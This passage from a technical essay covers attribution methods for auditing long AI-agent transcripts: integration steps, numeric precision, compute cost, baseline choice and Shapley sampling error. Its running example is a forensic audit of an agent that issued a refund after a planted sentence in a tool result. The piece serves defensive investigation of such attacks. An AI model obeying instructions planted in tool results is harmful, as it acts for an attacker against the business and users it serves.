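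Achara and colleagues needed more points for a question with 205 tokens of text. They used 128 other questions as baselines and computed a separate integral for each. For 123 baselines, 512 points were enough. The other five got 2,048 each, bringing the total to 73,216 gradient computations for one explanation. They checked each baseline's gap before averaging, so that gaps of opposite sign could not cancel. Even for the same model and question, the right number of points can vary fourfold between baselines.

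Step counts vary similarly in research on images. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) used 64 steps for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and the errors in individual contributions were at least a hundred times smaller than typical contributions. They used 512 steps for a Transformer that classifies photographs. For one class of photographs, the gap fell from 1.8% of the change at 128 steps to 0.2% at 512, but for another it was still 1.1% at 512. These percentages describe averages over a class, in which errors for single images can offset each other.

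*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) used Integrated Gradients with just five integration steps to measure how the steps in a model's chain of reasoning influence one another. The method did only slightly better than plain gradients and took much more compute. With so few integration steps, the result is weak evidence of how well the exact integral would have performed.

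None of these studies varied input length while holding the model and task fixed, and searches have not found one that did. The nearest is *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), which reports median gaps on four text datasets, from single sentences to full film reviews. It compares methods within each dataset, and the datasets differ in task and wording as well as length. An auditor with a 60,000-token transcript therefore has no published step count to copy. A first trial with 500 steps would be reasonable, but only the checks on that transcript can show whether 500 is enough.

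Adding steps also doesn't fix problems with the path itself. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out that at α = 0.01, an input blended with an all-zero baseline is almost indistinguishable from no input. It concludes that Integrated Gradients performs poorly for language models because such blends are unlike ordinary text. More steps make the total of the gradients more accurate, but that total still includes gradients from inputs the model never encountered in training.

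### Getting more from each step

Uneven spacing can reduce the error without adding points. According to the bound for unequal steps, the best step width is proportional to 1/√|g′|, so where the gradient changes four times as fast, steps should be half as wide. In the sigmoid example, placing 16 of 20 midpoint steps between 0.4 and 0.6 recovers 0.9999 of the change instead of 0.71.

Finding the jump is the difficult part. Swain and Singhi estimated the average |g′| from 200 images, computed the best points for the network once and reused them for about 40,000 other images. Their procedure, RiemannOpt, reduced the average relative gap from 0.71 to 0.40 with 16 points and from 0.37 to 0.22 with 32. With 128 points the gap barely changed, from 0.066 to 0.065. The method worked because gradients changed fastest at about the same place for most images, near α = 0.1, where a darkened image becomes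 bright enough for the network to recognize.

Transcripts probably won't be so uniform, since the jump may depend on the action, the baseline and the text. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) instead adds a first stage that divides the path into intervals, and gets a smaller gap than even spacing for any total number of steps. An auditor could do something similar by running the model forward at a few dozen points along the path and adding steps where F changes most. This could miss a stretch where two units have strong opposing effects and F barely changes, so every part of the path should keep some steps.

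#### Moving one token at a time

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) changes the path instead. For each word, the baseline is the full text with only that word replaced by a mask token, so only that word's embedding changes along the path. The length of each path then doesn't depend on n, and the blended inputs stay close to real text. The method computes one integral per word, so a text of N words takes about N times as much compute as a single integral.

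Enguehard compared the two methods on sentences averaging about 25 words, by masking the top-scoring 20% of each sentence and measuring how far the model's prediction fell. With ordinary Integrated Gradients, going from 50 steps to 250 shrank the gap from 0.304 to 0.055 but increased the fall only from 0.345 to 0.352. The sequential method reached 0.373 with ten steps per word, using about as much compute as the 250-step run. On these short sentences, the choice of path therefore affected the ranking more than computing the integral more accurately did.

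However, the sequential method is less useful for an audit than it seems, because it gives each word a leave-one-out score, apart from a scaling factor common to all words. By the method's completeness property, the scores within a word add up to F(x) minus F with that word masked. The auditor can compute this difference exactly with one forward run per word plus one for the full text, without gradients or steps. Like other leave-one-out scores, it misses repeated causes.

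#### Models with exact integrals

A finite sum can give the exact integral when a network's output is a polynomial in its inputs. Feng and colleagues built such a network for graphs using only sums, scalings and squares. Each block at most doubles the polynomial's degree, so the output of L blocks has degree at most 2ᴸ, and the gradient along the path has degree at most 2ᴸ − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which chooses the positions and weights of the points together, integrates this gradient exactly with 2ᴸ⁻¹ points. Their four-block network needed eight points, and the remaining gap was no larger than rounding error.

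The network was about as accurate as a standard one, losing less than one percentage point on four of five datasets and gaining slightly on the fifth. But the guarantee doesn't cover the softmax function that attention uses to turn scores into weights. Even for a language model rebuilt from polynomials, exact attribution would be impractical at today's depths, since 32 blocks would require 2³¹ points, or about two billion. Exactness also made little difference in the paper's own tests, where ordinary Integrated Gradients on the same network identified the important parts of the graphs almost as well.

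Another exact method works for networks made only of linear pieces, so it doesn't cover attention either. Swain and Singhi estimate that it needs about 14,000 gradient computations per image for large models.

### Rounding

Language models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, whose rounding errors become noticeable when there are many steps. Two formats are common. FP16 keeps about three significant digits but can't represent numbers above 65,504, while BF16 covers nearly the range of 32-bit numbers (FP32) but keeps only two to three digits. In one attribution run on a Llama model, Achara and colleagues got infinite or undefined values in FP16 and finite values in BF16. Overflow would explain this, although they don't name a cause.

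Adding more steps can make the result worse if the gradients are summed in BF16. BF16 can't represent 257, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. If a program adds up 1,000 gradients of 1, the running total stops at 256 and the average comes out as 0.256 instead of 1. Keeping the running total in FP32 fixes this and adds little overhead, because the model itself can still run in 16 bits.

The blended embeddings also lose detail in BF16. With 1,000 steps and an all-zero baseline, neighboring points near the end of the path differ by about 0.1%, while neighboring BF16 numbers differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. Each number in an embedding therefore stays the same for several steps and then jumps. The check at the end is also less precise. BF16 numbers around 50 are 0.25 apart, which is too coarse to measure a gap of 0.05 in a log-probability of −50. Achara and colleagues used FP32 for their most accurate integrals,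 and with baselines closely matched to the questions, the largest gap was about 0.00001.

### Cost at 100,000 tokens

Each step takes far more computation on a long transcript than on a short one. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, one step on an input of 100,000 tokens takes roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, about 300 times as many as a step on 1,000 tokens. The forward run takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 1.6 × 10¹⁵, plus about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ for attention, which grows with the square of the input length. The backward run and some recomputation to save memory account for the rest.

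On a graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the totals would be:

| Steps | Time on one processor |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13 minutes |
| 500 | 5.3 hours |
| 2,048 | 22 hours |

These times assume that the number of steps doesn't grow with length. If it had to grow as the square root of the length, going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens would multiply the total computing time by about 3,000. The steps are independent, so they can be split among several processors, but each step needs a full computation because every embedding changes from one step to the next.

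Memory use depends on context length and hardly at all on the number of steps, because the program can discard each step's intermediate results after adding its gradients to the running total. The backward pass needs those intermediate results, and storing all of them for 100,000 tokens would take roughly 400 gigabytes. Storing only one vector per token per layer and recomputing the rest takes about 26 gigabytes, and the running total of gradients in FP32 adds 1.6 gigabytes. The program must also compute attention in blocks, because a full table of attention weights would take 20 gigabytes for each head in each layer.

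Exact leave-one-out scores for 200 units take 201 forward runs, about a ninth of the compute for 500 steps of Integrated Gradients. But Integrated Gradients scores each of the 100,000 tokens, so the auditor can redraw the boundaries between units afterwards without running the model again.

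## Choosing a baseline for missing text

Every attribution score compares the transcript with a baseline, which is a version with something missing. A black picture is a reasonable baseline for images, but text has no obvious equivalent. The auditor therefore has to choose a baseline, and different choices can give different scores for the same model and transcript.

### Ways to represent absence

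An auditor can replace a unit's embeddings, replace its words, remove it, or leave it in place and stop the model from reading it.

| Baseline | What happens to the unit | What the comparison assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embeddings | Vectors of zeros replace its tokens | A vector of zeros carries no information |
| Padding tokens | Filler replaces its tokens, normally used to make texts equally long | The model ignores filler even where it expects text |
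| Mask tokens | A marker for hidden words replaces its tokens | Absent text is like text the model has to guess |
| Average embedding | The mean of all token embeddings replaces each token | The average of all words means nothing in particular |
| Neutral text | Ordinary, irrelevant words replace its words | The new words don't affect the action |
| Deletion | The text closes up around the gap | The shorter text is a fair picture of the run without the unit |
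| Attention masking | The tokens stay, but no other token can draw on them | A gap in the positions has no effect of its own |

Removal-based methods depend on this choice as much as Integrated Gradients does. The value function v(S) is undefined until someone decides what happens to the units outside S. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) call this choice the Replace function in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They point out that any statement about a feature's importance refers to some counterfactual input, even when nobody mentions one.

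Deletion is also a choice of baseline, because it changes the length of the text and the positions of later tokens. Another option is to keep the position but leave its content open. For each token of a prompt, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probability of the response given the full prompt with its probability when that token could be anything in the vocabulary.

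### How a different baseline changes the scores

A linear model shows the effect most simply. Let F(x) = c + Σ wᵢxᵢ. The gradient for input i is wᵢ everywhere on the path, so

IGᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

If the auditor replaces the baseline x′ with another baseline x″, the score changes by

wᵢ(x′ᵢ − x″ᵢ)

which is the weight times the difference between the baselines. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values shift by the same amount if removing an input means setting it to its baseline, because all three scores coincide in a linear model.

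The shift does not depend on the input xᵢ. If the weights are the same at every position and one baseline vector stands in for every token, all tokens shift equally, regardless of content. Long units therefore shift more than short ones. Suppose the new baseline adds 0.001 to each token's score. A tool result of 300 tokens that scored 3.0 now scores 3.3, while a log of 2,500 tokens that scored 1.0 now scores 3.5 and ranks first. Over 60,000 tokens the shifts add up to 60, but the completeness gap stays at zero because F at the baseline falls by the same amount.

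In a nonlinear model, a unit's score also depends on the baselines of other units. Take x₁x₂ at (1, 1) again, with the planted sentence as x₁ and the memory of well-rated refunds as x₂. For a baseline (b₁, b₂), the score of the planted sentence is

IG₁ = (1 − b₁)(1 + b₂) / 2

Changing only the memory's baseline, from 0 to 0.2, raises the planted sentence's score from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers the memory's from 0.5 to 0.4, so the total is still 1.

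Many such interactions can add up within a single score. If F is a sum of terms qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, one for each pair of inputs, and the baseline of every other input j changes by δⱼ, then the score of input i changes by ½(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) Σ qᵢⱼδⱼ. In the refund transcript, unit 37 can interact with 199 others, so small changes of the same sign could add up to a considerable change in its score, even if its own baseline stays the same. But if the model's output hardly responds to the inputs near either baseline, switching baselines may make little difference.

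### The case for zeros, and the evidence on special tokens

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended zero embeddings as the baseline for text. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a vector of zeros represents the extreme of unimportance. They acknowledged that, unlike a black image, this vector is not a valid input to a text network. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) object in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* that multiplying by zero makes a strong assumption about the geometry of the embedding space. They instead train a baseline vector and a masking program together to hide as many tokens as possible while keeping the model's prediction nearly the same. The learned vector, however, depends on the training examples and on how much change in the prediction they allow.

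Sundararajan and colleagues also advise checking that the output at the baseline is near zero. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* applied this check to mask and padding tokens, and got these outputs for sequences of different lengths:

| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

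The paper's experiments used BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words, and the smaller DistilBERT to classify the sentiment of reviews. They also used BERT to find answers in a passage. The table doesn't specify which model and task produced these outputs, but they can't be probabilities because some exceed 1. By the near-zero test, mask tokens are the better baseline from 10 tokens up, and padding doesn't get steadily closer to neutral as length increases. But 100 tokens is only a third of an average unit in the refund transcript, so the table doesn't show how either baseline would behave at 60,000 tokens.

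The results for another model favored zero embeddings. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* compared four baselines on a model that rates how strongly a text expresses goal-directed action. The model was built from RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and the texts had at most 64 tokens. Zero embeddings gave outputs closer to zero than mask tokens did at every length. Mask tokens also produced the worst rankings of words, although the differences were small. An auditor who chose the baseline with the smallest completeness gap relative to the change in output would still have chosen mask tokens.

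The near-zero test also needs adapting for an audit. A sentiment score of zero can be neutral, but a log-probability of zero means a probability of 1, so a baseline that passed the test literally would make the refund certain. A very low log-probability is also a problem. If 60,000 zero vectors lower the log-probability of the refund call to −80, mostly because the model no longer produces well-formed tool calls, the scores mainly show how the transcript led the model to make any tool call at all. If the value function instead compares the refund with a status check, like the two-action function above, a value of zero means that both actions are equally likely under the baseline.

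A baseline can produce a neutral output and still contain information. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a microscope, altered slightly so that a network's score for "elephant" is zero. Attributions computed with this image as the baseline could reflect the altered photograph as well as the input.

#### A test with known causes

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested baselines against a known answer. They added artificial tokens to texts, trained classifiers on data where those tokens determined the label, and checked that the classifiers relied on them. They then measured how often each attribution method ranked these tokens at the top. For BERT, with one decisive token per text, Integrated Gradients ranked that token first in the following shares of texts.

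| Baseline | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero embeddings | 29% | 59% | 41% |
| Mask tokens | 71% | 99% | 69% |
| Padding tokens | 79% | 28% | 36% |

Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference, so here the baseline mattered much more than the accuracy of the integral. Padding was the best choice for reviews of about 20 tokens and the worst for reviews about ten times as long. The datasets differ in more than length, but a baseline that works on short texts may not work on longer ones. The ranking of baselines doesn't carry over between models either. For an older type of network, attribution found the decisive token in at least 99% of cases with each of the three baselines.

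The choice of baseline can also change which attribution method seems best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested methods on variables inside models. Gradient-based methods that did well with values swapped in from another input did much worse with the variables set to zero.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A transcript with 300 zero vectors in the middle is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. Some researchers object that the output may then change because the input is strange and not because information is missing. Hase and colleagues find this objection incomplete, since for a given trained model, replacing the features unambiguously did change the prediction. The problem is that people expect the attribution score to reflect what the model learned from data, but a model's response to an unfamiliar input also depends on its random starting weights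 and on settings its designers chose for other reasons.

Their example is a classifier trained on single words. An explanation that replaces the word with a mask token compares each prediction with the prediction for the mask. The mask never occurred in training, so each score depends partly on an output that the training data did not determine.

To compare replacements, Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and measured how much accuracy fell, as a rough indication of how strange each version was to the model. Attention masking and mask tokens reduced accuracy least for the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers they tested. On film reviews, zero embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than mask tokens did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.7 points more than attention masking did. Averaging predictions over plausible replacement words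 often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method did. Although this method is designed to produce natural text, plausible words can also mislead a classifier, so the fall in accuracy doesn't only reflect how strange the text is to the model.

They also trained classifiers on ordinary examples and on copies with most of their tokens removed. This made the classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete inputs and nearly eliminated the differences between replacements, but lowered their accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.7 points on average. A developer could prepare a model for audits this way, but an auditor can't do it afterwards because the retrained model would not be the one that issued the refund.

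#### Models trained with missing text

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about autoregressive and masked-diffusion language models. An autoregressive model, the standard kind, learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. It never learns that a particular vector means "no information here", so zero embeddings and padding are unfamiliar to it. A masked-diffusion model does learn to respond to missing input, because it is trained to restore text in which mask tokens have replaced a random share of the tokens, from almost none to almost all. For their own masked-diffusion model, Steerling-8B, they use the mask embedding as the baseline for Integrated Gradients.

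The argument is strong for ablations that replace whole tokens with masks, since the model was given such inputs throughout training. It is weaker for Integrated Gradients, because training covers only the two ends of the path from mask to token, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as running through states the model was trained on. A vector halfway between a mask and a word is as out-of-distribution for this model as other blends are for an autoregressive one.

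A mask also marks text as unknown rather than absent. If masks replace every token of the planted sentence and a later message quotes it, a masked-diffusion model can infer the hidden text. Autoregressive models lack a trained marker for absence, but they have been trained on countless texts that don't contain a given sentence, so a well-formed transcript with different content can still be close to their training data. For these models, that favors editing the text rather than the embeddings.

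### Replacing a tool result

Unlike ordinary documents, agent transcripts pair each tool call with a result and separate messages with special markers. If the auditor deletes unit 37 but leaves the call before it, that call has no result. The model may then repeat the lookup, and some APIs reject such a transcript. Deleting the call as well fixes the format, but the auditor is then comparing against an agent that never looked up the order, and later messages may refer to the missing lookup.

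Deletion also moves every later token 300 positions closer to the start. Attention masking avoids this, but the mask has to apply to every later token. If it applies only to the refund call, information from unit 37 can still reach the call through the model's internal representations of units 38 to 200. The markers around the message should stay unmasked, or the format breaks as it does with deletion.

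Removing part of a prompt can change the task. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes an arithmetic problem about how long two people need to finish a puzzle. When the researchers removed the size of the puzzle and the people's speeds, the answer changed in only one of five samples. With nothing left to calculate, the model defaulted to small, generic numbers of hours, which usually matched its original answer. Removing the request to convert units changed the answer in all five samples. The facts behind the calculation therefore seemed less important than the units of the answer. Similarly, if an agent tends to issue refunds when it lacks information, the text that caused a refund would look unimportant, because the agent would tend to issue the refund without it.

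The auditor can keep the format intact by replacing the tool result with a neutral one, such as "The lookup returned no information", or by changing only the planted sentence and keeping the order data. The invented figures below show how the scores might differ. The scores cover only the choice of the refund tool, so that the order number doesn't inflate them.

| Version of unit 37 | Probability of refund | Score |
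|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | – |
| Deleted, with the call left in place | 0.001 | 6.2 |
| Neutral result | 0.005 | 4.6 |
| Minimally edited result | 0.02 | 3.2 |

Only the last score measures the effect of the planted sentence alone. Substituting the neutral result also removes the order data, which adds 1.4 to the score. Deletion also leaves the call without a result, which adds another 1.6. An auditor who reported 6.2 as the effect of the attack would be including the effects of missing data and a broken format.

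The neutral result can still influence the agent, because a failed lookup gives it a reason to try again or apologize. But a program can insert it for every tool result, so it suits a first pass over the transcript. A minimal edit suits the units that look suspicious after that pass. Someone has to decide which sentence to change, and any text left in both versions is credited with no effect, including a second hidden instruction that the auditor missed. All three replacements leave units 38 to 200 unchanged, unless the auditor has the agent regenerate them.

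#### Using the edited result as a baseline

A minimally edited text can also be the baseline for Integrated Gradients. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024) does the reverse, using the original toxic text as the baseline and a version with a few changed words as the input, to find which substitutions mattered most. Either way, tokens shared by both versions score zero, so for the refund all the credit would go to the tokens of the planted sentence. Two forward runs are enough to measure the total effect of those tokens, so the gradients are useful only for dividing that effect among them.

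The two texts must have the same number of tokens, and making them match can ruin the comparison. Achara and colleagues compared prompts about fictional medical conditions with and without a test result. In one case, adding the result lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479 when both prompts ran normally. To compute Integrated Gradients, they aligned the shorter prompt with the longer one by padding the unmatched positions. Compared with the padded prompt, the test result raised uncertainty by 0.003. The scores summed almost exactly to this new difference, although the effect they were supposed to explain had disappeared. Alignment changed the difference by 0.20 to 0.54 in all four cases tested.

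The auditor can detect this problem before computing any gradients by running the baseline text both normally and in its prepared form. In the refund case, the auditor can avoid the problem by replacing the planted sentence with a harmless one with the same number of tokens.

### Averaging over several baselines

An auditor who has no reason to prefer one baseline can compute the scores for several and average them. The averaged scores add up to F(x) minus the mean output over the baselines. In a linear model, averaging the scores gives the same result as using the average of the baselines, so it has no benefit. In a nonlinear model the results differ, and averaging the scores avoids relying on an average embedding that corresponds to no real text.

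Using more baselines takes more computation. Leave-one-out scores for 200 units with ten replacements each take 2,001 forward runs instead of 201. Integrated Gradients with 500 steps and ten baselines would take about 53 hours for 100,000 tokens on the processor assumed earlier. Achara and colleagues reduced the computation in their main experiments by drawing one baseline and one point on its path for each sample. This needs far fewer gradients than a full integral for every baseline, but it adds sampling error. They used 256 other questions as baselines with 512 samples for one model, and three sets of 1,024 baselines with 1,024 samples each for another.

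Averaging a unit's scores can hide large differences between replacements. If unit 37 scores 6 with one replacement and 0 with nine others, its mean is 0.6, the same as a unit that scores 0.6 every time. The nine replacements may each contain some other reason for a refund, in which case the zeros show that unit 37 was one of several sufficient causes. The same problem affects tests of attribution methods. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, attention masking and mask tokens, so the averages don't show whether a finding holds for each method of removal.

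The result also depends on whether the auditor averages probabilities or their logarithms. Suppose the refund has a probability of 0.5 in the original transcript, 0.5 with one replacement for unit 37 and 0.0005 with another. Averaging the two log-probabilities gives unit 37 a score of 3.5. Averaging the two probabilities before taking the logarithm, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* does for an unknown token, gives 0.7. The replacement that almost prevents the refund greatly raises the first score, but it has less effect on the second because the other replacement leaves the refund just as likely.

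Choosing replacements by how plausible they are introduces its own bias. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) examined a method that uses BERT to propose replacement words and averages over them. If the surrounding text makes a word highly predictable, BERT mostly proposes the same word, so the word gets a score near zero however much the classifier relies on it. They found no evidence across six measures and three datasets that the method was better than plain leave-one-out. However, natural replacements did improve LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to many altered inputs.

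This bias is more likely to matter in long transcripts because they repeat so much text. If unit 37 and a later message both contain the planted sentence, a model asked to fill the gap in unit 37 may copy the sentence back from the later message. The baseline then still contains the attack, and averaging over a hundred such replacements would not remove it. The auditor should read a sample of the replacements and report the scores for each type of baseline separately.

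## How many samples a long input requires

Once the auditor has chosen the units, the value function and the baseline, the Shapley values are fixed. There are far too many subsets to run the model on all of them, so the auditor runs it on a random selection and estimates the Shapley values. The estimates differ somewhat from one random selection to another, and the estimator variance measures how much.

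### Three sampling methods

Permutation sampling, described earlier, averages each unit's contributions over M random orders of adding the units. The model runs once after each addition, so each order takes about n runs and gives one contribution per unit.

KernelSHAP estimates the same values by regression.

1. Draw a subset size s between 1 and n − 1, with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), and then a random subset S of that size.
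2. Run the model to get v(S).
3. After many such runs, use least squares to find the n scores for which v(∅) plus the scores of the units in S comes closest to v(S). Require all n scores to sum to v(N) − v(∅).

If the regression included every subset, weighted by its probability of being drawn, the solution would be exactly the Shapley values. Each run helps estimate all n scores, but with fewer than n − 1 runs the regression has no unique solution. The draw favors very small and very large subsets. With 200 units, about 17% of the runs keep only one unit or remove only one.

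ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, also uses regression.

1. Keep or remove each unit with probability ½, independently of the others.
2. Run the model to get the probability p of the fixed output, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
3. After all the runs, fit a weighted sum of the units to these values with LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the total absolute size of the weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero.
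4. Use the weights as scores.

Because the output is fixed, the only randomness in all three methods comes from the choice of orders or subsets. But the methods don't all estimate the same score. If ContextCite used every subset and no penalty, its weights would be Banzhaf values, which average a unit's contribution equally over all subsets of the other units. Shapley values instead give equal weight to each subset size.

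### A bound for permutation sampling

Suppose the values of v lie within a range of width r. Each contribution then lies between −r and r. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of M independent numbers in such a range can stray from its expected value:

P(estimate of φᵢ is off by e or more) ≤ 2 exp(−Me² / (2r²))

*Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) uses the inequality in this way to find the number of samples for a single score. An auditor needs all n scores to be accurate at once. The probability that at least one of them is off is at most the sum of the n separate probabilities, which statisticians call the union bound. Setting that sum, 2n exp(−Me² / (2r²)), equal to an acceptable failure probability d and solving for M gives

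M = (2r² / e²) ln(2n / d)

For the refund transcript, let v be the probability of the refund call, so r = 1. To keep all 200 scores within 0.05 with 95% probability, the auditor needs 800 × ln 8,000 ≈ 7,190 orders, each requiring 200 model runs, for a total of about 1.44 million runs. Because partial transcripts are shorter than the full one, an average run would take about two seconds with the model and processor assumed earlier, and the whole calculation would take about 33 days.

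Only the ratio of e to r matters. If v is a log-probability that ranges over 20 and the auditor accepts errors of 1, the auditor still needs 7,190 orders. Limiting errors to 0.05 would take 400 times as many. Log-probabilities also have no lower limit, so the auditor may not know r in advance.

This worst-case bound holds even if a unit's contributions swing between −r and r at random. If adding a unit never lowers v, the contributions lie between 0 and r, and a quarter as many orders are enough. Typical cases need fewer still. For example, if the refund requires both the planted sentence and the memory of well-rated refunds, each contributes 1 in half of the orders and 0 in the rest. About 385 orders then keep both estimates within 0.05 in 95% of repetitions.

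*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019), which uses Shapley values to price training data, gives a similar bound with an extra factor of n. For the same e, that would mean 1.44 million orders and 288 million runs. The bound is on the square root of the total squared error over all scores. If each of 200 scores is off by 0.05, that square root is 0.71, so keeping it to 0.05 requires much smaller individual errors. A limit on each individual error is more useful to an auditor who wants to know whether unit 37 outranks the others.

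### What changes as the transcript grows

The table applies the bound to transcripts of different lengths, assuming that v changes by 1 in total. It compares a fixed error of 0.05 with an error equal to the average score, 1/n.

| Units | Orders for an error of 0.05 | Model runs | Orders for an error of 1/n | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,348 | 107,000 | 5,348 | 107,000 |
| 200 | 7,190 | 1.4 million | 719,000 | 144 million |
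| 2,000 | 9,032 | 18 million | 90 million | 181 billion |

Going from 200 to 2,000 units multiplies the runs per order by ten. It also means ten times as many scores must be accurate at once, but this raises the number of orders by only 26% because n is inside a logarithm. The last two columns grow much faster because a fixed total is divided among more units, which makes the average score smaller. An error of 0.05 is small compared with a score of 0.5, but it is ten times the average score in a transcript of 200 units.

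The absolute error for a fixed number of orders may not grow with transcript length. In the example with two joint causes, the planted sentence gets credit whenever it is added after the memory, and 1,800 more irrelevant units don't change how often that happens. With 100 orders, the standard deviation of its score is 0.05 for any transcript length.

A similar result holds for all the scores together if adding a unit never lowers v. The contributions in each order are then nonnegative and sum to the total change, r, so their squares sum to at most r². Averaging over M orders divides the variance by M, so the expected total squared error over all units is at most r²/M, regardless of n. In this case, the extra factor of n makes the bound of Jia and colleagues much looser than necessary.

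Real models also respond slightly to irrelevant text. Suppose each irrelevant unit's contribution to the log-probability varies from order to order with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaged over 100 orders, each unit's score has a typical error of 0.01. The largest error is about 0.030 among 200 such units and about 0.036 among 2,000, so a cause that scores 3 remains easy to see. But if the transcript contains hundreds of real causes with scores around 0.01, their ranking is mostly due to chance.

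Yang, Yin and colleagues (*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, 2023) measured such instability on a BERT model that classifies restaurant reviews. They explained 500 reviews five times each, with different random seeds, and compared the token rankings.

| Method | Rank correlation between repetitions | Tokens shared by the two top fives |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 runs | 0.04 | 0.4 |
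| KernelSHAP, 200 runs | 0.16 | 1.1 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 runs | 0.37 | 2.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 runs | 0.63 | 3.7 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.4 |

The rankings agreed less as the text got longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. With a fixed number of KernelSHAP runs, longer texts get fewer runs per token, which explains at least part of the decline. Rank correlation also drops when unimportant tokens change order, which matters little to an auditor, so the overlap between the top five tokens is more relevant. With 200 runs, a common setting at the time, two repetitions shared only about one of their top five tokens. With 25 runs, the average squared difference between repetitions was nearly zero, even though the rankings were almost unrelated. When scores are small, small absolute errors therefore don't show that the ranking is reliable.

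### Repeating the sampling to measure the error

An estimate can be wrong because it varies from one random selection to the next, or because it is biased, meaning that even its average over many repetitions differs from the true value. Repeating the calculation reveals variance but not bias, since biased estimates can all be wrong by a similar amount.

KernelSHAP's error is almost all variance rather than bias. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measured both by repeating the estimation 250 times for a model that predicts income from census data. They also derived a provably unbiased version, but on four datasets it needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original for the same accuracy, so removing the negligible bias was not worth the extra computation. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, later proved that the original's error approaches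 a normal distribution and shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of sampled subsets.

An auditor can estimate most of KernelSHAP's sampling error by repeating the method and comparing the scores. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation of any score falls to a small share, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If that share is 5% after 2,000 model runs, reaching 1% takes 25 times as many, or 50,000.

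This rule can allow too much error when one score is much larger than the rest. If the lookup that supplied the order number scores 18 and the lowest score is zero, the rule allows a standard deviation of 0.18. That is precise enough to measure an attack that scores 3.2, but not twenty copies of an attack that score 0.35 each. The auditor should base the limit on the smallest effect that would matter to the audit.

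The standard deviation is itself an estimate, which Covert and Lee obtain by splitting the runs into groups and comparing the groups' scores. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, found that this occasionally gave highly erroneous results, because small groups make the regression unstable. Bootstrapping worked better. It draws many new samples from the completed runs, with replacement, and recomputes the scores for each, so it needs no further model runs.

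### Reducing the variance

#### Pairing each sample with its opposite

For x₁x₂, one order gives an estimate of (0, 1) and the reverse order gives (1, 0), so their average is exactly (1/2, 1/2). Paired sampling applies this to every draw by pairing each order with its reverse in permutation sampling, and each subset with its complement (the units the subset leaves out) in KernelSHAP.

Covert and Lee found that pairing made KernelSHAP about nine times as fast on average, partly because pairing cancels the error from interactions between two units. Across an order and its reverse, each of the two units comes after the other once, so they share the credit for their interaction equally. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that if v contains no interactions among three or more units, one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values. For 200 units, this takes 400 model runs instead of 1.44 million.

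When more than two units interact, the estimate from one order and its reverse can be badly wrong. If three units are all necessary for the refund, the estimate gives 1/2 to the first unit in the order, 1/2 to the last and nothing to the middle one, although each should get 1/3. If any one of five copies of the planted sentence is enough, two copies get 1/2 each and the other three get nothing, although each should get 1/5.

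The auditor can check for interactions among three or more units by computing the scores from two unrelated pairs of orders, which takes about 800 runs. If the scores differ, such interactions exist and the auditor needs more orders. If the scores agree, that is some evidence that there are no such interactions, but not proof.

Mayer and Wüthrich prove that when the units fall into groups that don't interact, permutation sampling gives the exact total for each group from even a single order, although the split within a group may be wrong. For example, some units might affect only the decision to refund and others only the amount, so that the two groups' effects on the log-probability of the call add up. KernelSHAP lacks this property, but it gave more precise scores for the same number of model runs in their example with ten inputs.

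#### Correcting with a simpler model

A control variate is a second quantity that the auditor can both estimate by sampling and calculate exactly. Suppose a simple approximation of the model assigns unit i the exact Shapley value ψᵢ. The auditor estimates both scores from the same random subsets and applies the correction

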